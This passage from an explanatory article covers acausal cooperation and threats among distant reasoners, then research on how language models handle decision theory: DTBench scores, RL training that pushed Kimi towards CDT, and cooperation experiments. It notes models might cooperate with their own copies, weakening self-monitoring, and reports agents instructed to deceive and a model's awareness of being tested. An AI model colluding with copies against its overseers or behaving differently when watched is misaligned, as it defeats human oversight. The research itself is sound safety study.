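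Critch, who proved that FairBots with limited proof searches can cooperate, has heard of people whose mental health suffered from thinking about acausal trade. He believes that no powerful information hazard about acausal trade holds up under careful reasoning, and thinks the harm comes mostly from presentations that focus on the worst cases. If someone remains afraid, it makes more sense to treat the fear as anxiety than as an unsolved problem, and talking to a friend or a doctor will probably help more than further reading.

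### Cooperation among distant reasoners

The main reply to the basilisk is that people can't model a future AI system. More capable agents might be able to model each other, so this reply doesn't settle whether they would make threats. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives reasons to expect cooperation instead.

Oesterheld starts from a variant of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people who reason alike each choose between adding $2 to everyone else's payoff and adding $5 to their own. If all of them give, each gets $38, and if none do, each gets $5. He argues that agents in a very large universe face the same choice whenever they care about what happens far away. He calls cooperation on this basis multiverse-wide superrationality, and later writers call it ECL.

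Suppose one agent cares only about reducing suffering, and little suffering remains where it lives. It can either reduce suffering slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to it, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to distant agents with other values. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art lives in a fascinating world full of suffering that it could easily relieve. If the first agent creates the happy society, it has evidence that the second will relieve the suffering.

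The agents do not have to be very similar. If an agent's cooperation makes each of a billion others 1% more likely to cooperate, the agent can expect 10 million more cooperators. Oesterheld denies that this is a Pascal's mugging, because the benefit is almost certain as long as the others' choices are mostly independent of one another. The benefit would be unlikely if the agent instead had a 1% chance of influencing all of them and a 99% chance of influencing none.

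This kind of cooperation doesn't depend on rewards, so it makes sense to help cooperators who could never return the favour. Pretending to help is pointless, because similar agents would then pretend too. But cooperation is impossible if there is nothing to gain. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king in another universe who wants only staples, each with 100 tons of steel. Every ton that one uses to make what the other wants is a ton less for what they want themselves, so neither gains by cooperating.

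Cooperative agents may not be kind. In another of Oesterheld's examples, twenty sadists play the donation game, and the payoff is hours to spend torturing a slave. They too do best by cooperating, which results in more torture. Agents who cooperate with one another may therefore still threaten those whose choices are not linked to theirs.

Linked agents have a reason not to threaten each other, because one agent's threats are evidence that others make threats too. The strength of the link needed to deter threats depends on how often targets give in. In the earlier threat game, a target who gives in transfers 10 units to the threatener. If the threat fails, the threatener loses 1 unit and the target loses 100. Suppose each agent can be either the threatener or the target, and gives in as often as the others do.

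| Chance that a target gives in | Average gain from making a threat | Average loss from receiving one | Threatening stops paying if it raises the chance of being threatened by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 9.45 | 14.5 | 65 percentage points |
| 80% | 7.8 | 28 | 28 points |
| 50% | 4.5 | 55 | 8 points |
| 10% | 0.1 | 91 | 0.1 points |

If targets refuse half the time, even a weak correlation between agents' decisions is enough to make threats a bad idea. If targets nearly always give in, only close copies have much reason to worry that if they make threats, the others will too.

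### Shared norms

Critch expects agents to settle on general norms more than they strike individual bargains, and he calls this "acausal normalcy". In many stories about acausal trade, two civilisations simulate each other simulating each other. Critch thinks writing out an argument about the other would take each of them far fewer resources. He also thinks a civilisation would do better to produce something that many others value than to please a single partner. It could also try to influence which norms the rest accept, for example by refusing certain trades, like a country that joins an embargo.

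Agreement on a norm seems circular if each party accepts the norm only because the others do. Critch answers this with Payor's lemma, a relative of Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm, and let S be the statement "if x is provable, then x is true". Suppose everyone will keep the norm if S is provable.

1. If x is true, S is true as well, whatever else is the case.
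2. Since step 1 is itself provable, a proof of x would give a proof of S.
3. If S were provable, everyone would keep the norm and x would be true. So if x is provable, x is true, which is exactly what S states.
4. These steps prove S, so everyone keeps the norm.

The lemma applies equally to bad norms, such as one requiring weak agents to hand over whatever strong ones demand, so Critch needs a separate reason to expect good norms. He thinks the most likely ones concern boundaries, such as skin, fences, firewalls and national borders, which others should cross only with the consent of whoever is inside. Almost all kinds of beings depend on some boundary, so he thinks almost all of them could accept such a norm.

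A norm of this kind would forbid invading another civilisation but might not forbid an acausal threat, since a distant threatener acts only in her own region. If she creates beings there and makes them suffer, the norm forbids this only if it also protects those beings. Critch also does not expect norms to enforce themselves. Humans often treat each other badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey such norms.

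### The damage a few threateners could do

Even if most agents cooperate, a few that make threats might do a great deal of harm. The Alignment Forum article points out that an agent able to bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a costly threat. Destroying things may also take fewer resources than creating them. Suppose one unit of resources produces either 5 units of benefit for someone else or 100 units of harm. If every cooperator spends one unit on another, each has a net gain of 4 units. An agent that spends one unit on carrying out a failed threat lowers the total by 101. If just under 4% of agents did this, they would cancel out all the gains.

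If acausal threats failed, they would be common only if threateners carried on anyway. Threateners who adapted to their targets would give up, leaving only those who had committed themselves without considering how targets would respond, or who enjoyed the harm.

Yudkowsky calls some extreme threateners "utility function inverters" because they pressure others by threatening to bring about the opposite of what those others value. He thinks sane agents should strongly oppose them, since nobody wants to live in a reality where such threats are a normal part of bargaining. His tentative rule is to destroy such agents without inverting their values in return. If a threatener is too far away to reach, an agent can only refuse its threats.

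Many kinds of agents could oppose acausal threats. Oesterheld notes that agents who disagree about the best future often agree about which futures to avoid, such as those full of war, suffering and premature death. Cooperators with very different values would therefore share an interest in discouraging threats to create such futures.

### What the disagreement depends on

Optimists and pessimists make different assumptions about how targets respond, how much threateners lose by harming them, and how similar agents are. If targets predictably refuse and threateners notice, threats should be rare even if threateners lose little by carrying them out. But the less a threatener loses, the larger the share of targets who must refuse to deter her. For example, if she gains 10 from each target who gives in and loses 10 each time she carries out a failed threat, she needs more than half of her targets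 to give in. If she loses only 0.01, she needs about one in a thousand. A population that refused 99% of threats would deter her in the first case but not in the second.

Similarity matters most for cooperation, and distant agents may not be similar enough. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* notes that an agent's influence over others weakens as they become less like it. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers the possibility that reasoners form separate clusters and influence only those in their own cluster. If threateners formed their own cluster, cooperators' restraint would not lead them to hold back. If agents knew too little about each other and had too little in common, they would neither trade nor make threats.

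Experiments on people provide only a little evidence. Oesterheld cites a prisoner's dilemma study by Shafir and Tversky in which 97% of players defected when told that the other player had defected, 84% when told that he had cooperated, and only 63% when not told his choice. We would expect this pattern if players treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's while it was still unknown, though the usual explanation is that they were irrational. Oesterheld doubts that people have strong intuitions of this kind in everyday life, and thinks superrationality matters little on Earth because there are few agents and ordinary ways of cooperating work well.

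No experiment could settle the underlying dispute. If someone cooperates with an exact copy and does well, a defender of CDT can answer that the copy would have cooperated anyway. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* reports a conversation in which Oesterheld roughly estimated that acting on the idea is worth as much to his values as multiplying his resources, and those of similar agents who share his values, by 1.5 to 5. The Center on Long-Term Risk carried out some of this research, but its *Overview* of the subject says the work is not currently one of the center's priorities.

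## How current AI systems reason about these problems

Large language models can explain what each of the main decision theories recommends. Researchers have asked the models which theory they favour and watched them play games against copies of themselves, other models and programs. A model may praise cooperation when questioned and still defect in a game, so its stated opinions are a poor guide to its choices.

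### Measuring opinions

Most of the evidence on AI models' opinions about these problems comes from a question set that Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024, now called DTBench. The research group Epoch AI describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's decision gives information about what similar agents will do. Of these, 407 test whether the model can reason correctly about a case, for example by working out what causal decision theory (CDT) would recommend. A second expert checked the answer key for these questions, and random guessing scores 40%. The other 130 ask for the model's own view, such as whether to take one box or two. They have no agreed answers, so researchers record whether the model's answer agrees with CDT, evidential decision theory (EDT), both or neither.

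The best models answer almost all the questions in the first group correctly. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 98% of them right. When such a model rejects causal decision theory, it probably isn't because it misunderstands what the theory recommends.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 compares several Claude models on both groups of questions. Models that reasoned more accurately also agreed more often with EDT, as in the 2024 study. Both scores rose when a model used more computation to answer. Anthropic runs the test because models that lean towards EDT might cooperate with their own copies without any contact. That would make it riskier to use a model to monitor itself, but might also make the model easier for others to cooperate with.

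### EDT or FDT

The trend towards EDT may really be a trend towards functional decision theory (FDT), because the two give the same answer to most of the attitude questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, the model concluded that FDT and EDT agreed, and it always chose their shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT rather than EDT, and it chose FDT's answer 10 times.

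In the 2026 study *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, researchers asked models to name the correct decision theory. Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each named functional decision theory (FDT) in all 100 samples. An informal poll, *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, found that the models polled took one box in Newcomb's problem and smoked in the smoking lesion problem, as FDT recommends.

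An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, fits this account less well. In a comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of that model's system card, a member of the DTBench team went through the questions on which the model did not fully agree with EDT. On 16 of them, the model could give the "CDT" answer for unrelated reasons. One question is whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her program will learn to act more like CDT than EDT. Opus 4.7 answered no every time. That counts as siding with CDT, but the model may only have thought a warning was unnecessary.

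That left 17 questions. EDT and FDT recommend the same answer on 13 of them, so Opus 4.7 departed from EDT mostly where a consistent follower of FDT would not have. Of the other four, ordinary EDT and FDT clearly differed on two, one mentioned EDT by name, and one was unclear. The results for Mythos 5 are more consistent with FDT, but they rely on the model's own account of what FDT recommends, and the two theories differ in only 12 transcripts.

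Even a unanimous answer may not reflect a stable preference. One commenter on the Kimi study suggested that models give the answer they expect the user to want, and that people who mention an obscure theory like FDT are usually fans of it. The question that produced 100 out of 100 did not mention FDT, so its wording alone can't explain the result. But people who ask a chatbot for the correct decision theory are an unusual group, and a model could have learned what many of them believe. The informal poll also suggests the models may be repeating views common in their training data, which includes LessWrong.

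### Training a model towards CDT

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* tested whether playing games could change a model's opinions. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. They used 32 dilemmas in which the other player was a copy of Kimi reading the same prompt. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "twin", but Kimi reliably recognised the game.

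If both copies cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 (10 in some of the dilemmas) and the cooperator loses 1. Kimi made 16 attempts at each prompt. The researchers graded each attempt by the average points it would earn against the other 15, then reinforced it according to how far its grade was above or below the group's average.

Suppose 12 of the 16 attempts cooperate. The grades are then:

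- Cooperators: (11 × 1 − 4 × 1) / 15 = 0.47
- Defectors: (12 × 2 + 3 × 0) / 15 = 1.6

Defectors score above the group's average of 0.75, so training makes defection more likely. With these payoffs, defectors score about 1.13 points more than cooperators in any mixed group. If all 16 cooperate, each gets a grade of 1, but none is above average, so training reinforces nothing. Training therefore doesn't reward Kimi for always cooperating, even though a model that always cooperates does better against its copies than one that always defects. As defection spreads, the average grade falls towards 0.

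The grading holds the other players' choices fixed when it scores each attempt, as CDT does when it evaluates an act. One commenter thought a training method that lowers the average score must be badly broken. Others pointed out that standard reinforcement learning works this way whenever copies of a model play each other. The trained model does better than the original against any fixed opponent, even though it does worse against itself.

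Developers could avoid this by giving each player the pair's combined score. Two cooperators earn 2 points between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 1, and two defectors earn 0, so cooperating always adds a point to the total. AI companies probably use shared rewards like this when they train teams of agents.

In a test with 1,000 samples, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory after 70 rounds of training. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from "EDT only" to "CDT only" and 2 moved the other way. The net change of 22 was about 32% of the questions it had originally answered "EDT only". Only 3 of those 24 questions were prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Most of the rest involved predictors or several parties, and 3 were abstract questions, so the effect of training was not limited to the kind of game Kimi had practised.

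Its new opinions depended heavily on how the researchers asked:

| Kimi's answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agrees more with CDT, after hearing that most LessWrong users take one box | 11.8% | 25.4% |

LessWrong users mostly favour cooperating, so the first two answers after training contradict each other. When a question mentioned the forum, Kimi seemed to reason its way to agreeing that cooperation was rational. Training may have made Kimi more likely to produce the argument for defecting without giving it a settled view.

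The researchers designed the experiment to produce the effect with few resources, and think it very unlikely that companies would train models on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary training with several agents might put similar pressure on a model, which would probably be weaker and noisier, though there could be far more training. The researchers have no good estimate of the effect's size in commercial models, and other training might easily reverse it.

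Defecting against a copy is also not obviously a mistake in this game, even under EDT. Two copies of a language model have the same chance of cooperating, but each samples its choice independently. If a model has exact information about that chance, its own choice gives it no further evidence about its copy's choice, so defecting is better under EDT. If its information only narrows the chance to either 0% or 100%, its own choice reveals its copy's, so cooperating is better.

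Suppose instead that it considers every chance from 0% to 100% equally likely. If it cooperates, it should expect its copy to cooperate with probability 2/3, and if it defects, with probability 1/3. The expected payoffs are:

- Cooperating: 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3
- Defecting: 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 0 = 2/3

EDT then recommends defecting. One commenter who generally prefers FDT thought that it too should probably recommend defecting in this training game.

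If reinforcement learning favours CDT, it is surprising that more capable models have been moving away from CDT. One of DTBench's developers took this as evidence that AI companies have not yet done much of the relevant training. The text models were trained on may also have influenced them more than the games they have played so far. Both findings could then be correct, and the trend could reverse if companies relied more on competitive training.

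### What models do in games

Published tests of models in one-shot dilemmas seem to disagree. In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six models played four social dilemmas, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player has a reason not to. The models defected throughout, whether large or small and whether or not they reasoned before answering. One of the games was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If both name $5, each gets $5. But if one names $4 instead, that player gets $6 and the other gets $2. Each player has a reason to name a slightly lower price than the other, until both name $2.

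By contrast, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that models cooperate under some conditions. The models' apparent special treatment of copies of themselves depended on whether they thought the other player's choices were correlated with theirs. When the choices were correlated, the models cooperated just as much with a stranger as with a copy.

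The two studies are compatible if the models respond to how strongly their own choice is linked to the other player's. In *CoopEval* every model played every other, so most opponents were different models, and a player had little reason to expect their choices to match its own. An FDT agent would also defect against such an opponent. This could explain why more capable models lean towards EDT or FDT on DTBench, while other studies that Tewolde and colleagues cite find that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. Better reasoning makes it easier to recognise that defecting scores higher against an independent opponent, and that a copy is not independent.

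Models may still misjudge how their decisions are linked to those of other models. *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (Chan, 2025) studies prediction in games where players influence each other without communicating. In a related comment, Chan argued that for different models to cooperate at a distance, they need more than a willingness to cooperate superrationally, as in Hofstadter's game. They also need other abilities, some possibly quite advanced. A model that simply expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with one that defects, and Chan thought there was some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 was vulnerable to this.

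Telling models to be rational does not have a consistent effect either. Cuhel and colleagues found that it pushed different model families in opposite directions. Perhaps some interpret "rational" as following the argument for defecting and others as following Hofstadter's argument for cooperating. Models also differed in how readily they forgave or exploited others in repeated games.

Outsiders can partly predict what a model will do. Given a model's choices in 5 to 10 scenarios, a simple method explained about half of the variation in its choices in new scenarios, and 70% at best. Someone who wanted to threaten a model could use the same method to estimate whether it would give in, without simulating it or seeing its code.

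### Cooperation without linked choices

Tewolde and colleagues also tested ways to make cooperation pay even for players whose choices have no connection. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. The players could use:

- **Repetition**, so that each can reward or punish the other later.
- **Reputation**, so that new partners can see how a player has behaved before.
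- **A mediator**, to whom players can hand over their decision. For example, it could cooperate for both if both delegate, but defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 2 by delegating as well and only 1 by defecting.
- **A contract**, under which players pay each other depending on what they do. If a lone defector has to pay the cooperator 1.5, each ends up with 1.5. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does.

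Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play produced much less cooperation when partners kept changing. Cooperation increased under all four arrangements when the researchers simulated a population in which the most successful models became more common. The models usually gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for their choices, so a CDT agent could have cooperated for the same reasons.

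The mediator in this example resembles CliqueBot, which cooperates only with its own copies. Language models can now write programs of this kind. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models could understand such programs. The models read 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and informative class names removed, and 84% of the time with every name in the code replaced by a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

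A 12% error rate would be low enough for the acausal trades described earlier. But in Mechanical Blackmail, an FDT agent would pay a blackmailer who misjudged 12% of the agents that would refuse. Newer models may well predict more accurately, but a model that chooses its moves directly with its own neural network is also much harder to read than a short program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other in ten matches. After each match, an agent could read its opponent's program and rewrite its own. Some agents were told only to maximise their score. Others were also told either to avoid deception or to deceive the opponent where this would help.

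The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints often, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The honest agents concentrated on defending themselves and lost a few points to the other two types. Over time the programs relied less on reading the opponent's code and more on how earlier rounds had gone. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, ending up close to tit for tat.

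The researchers used the scores to work out which types of agent would spread in a large population. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid and can take coins that belong to each other, the agents that only maximised their score took over the population. Being able to read an opponent's program therefore did not guarantee honest cooperation, which fits the folk theorem's conclusion that many outcomes can be stable. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is an easy test, since tit for tat is famous and was probably in the models' training data.

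### Acausal threats remain untested

None of these studies measures whether a model would resist an acausal threat. The deceptive agents tried to mislead their opponents, and the small neural networks in earlier experiments learned extortion over many rounds against an opponent they could observe. Neither case involved a target that had to work out for itself that someone might be threatening it.

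The published result closest to a test of an acausal threat comes from a DTBench question that adapts XOR Blackmail to a company scandal. Mythos 5 refused to pay, although EDT recommends paying. But in its reasoning it identified the problem, cited Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and its recommendation to refuse, and noted that the expected answer was no. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice. XOR Blackmail also involves no threat, so even a principled refusal would not show that a model can resist one.

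Knowing which decision theory a model favours isn't enough to predict how it will respond to threats either. FDT agents may still give in to a threatener whose policy is already fixed, while CDT agents ignore acausal threats but pay a blackmailer whose letter has arrived. If Kimi acted on its new opinions, training might have made it harder to threaten acausally and easier to blackmail directly. The researchers who trained it think CDT might make it harder for AI systems to coordinate against people, but might also make conflict between those systems more likely and cause them to overlook ways of avoiding the worst outcomes.

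Developers do not yet routinely test models on decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 list no section on it, though both came out after the Fable 5 system card.

A useful test of threats would use unfamiliar scenarios in which the model loses something by refusing. It would also vary whether the threatener had adapted to the model or had committed beforehand, because decision theories differ on when that matters. A purely acausal threat would be especially hard to test, because describing it in the prompt gives the model a message, and such a threat is supposed to work without one. If researchers leave the description out, the model's reasoning may never include the threatener, and its behaviour would then not show whether it could resist the threat.
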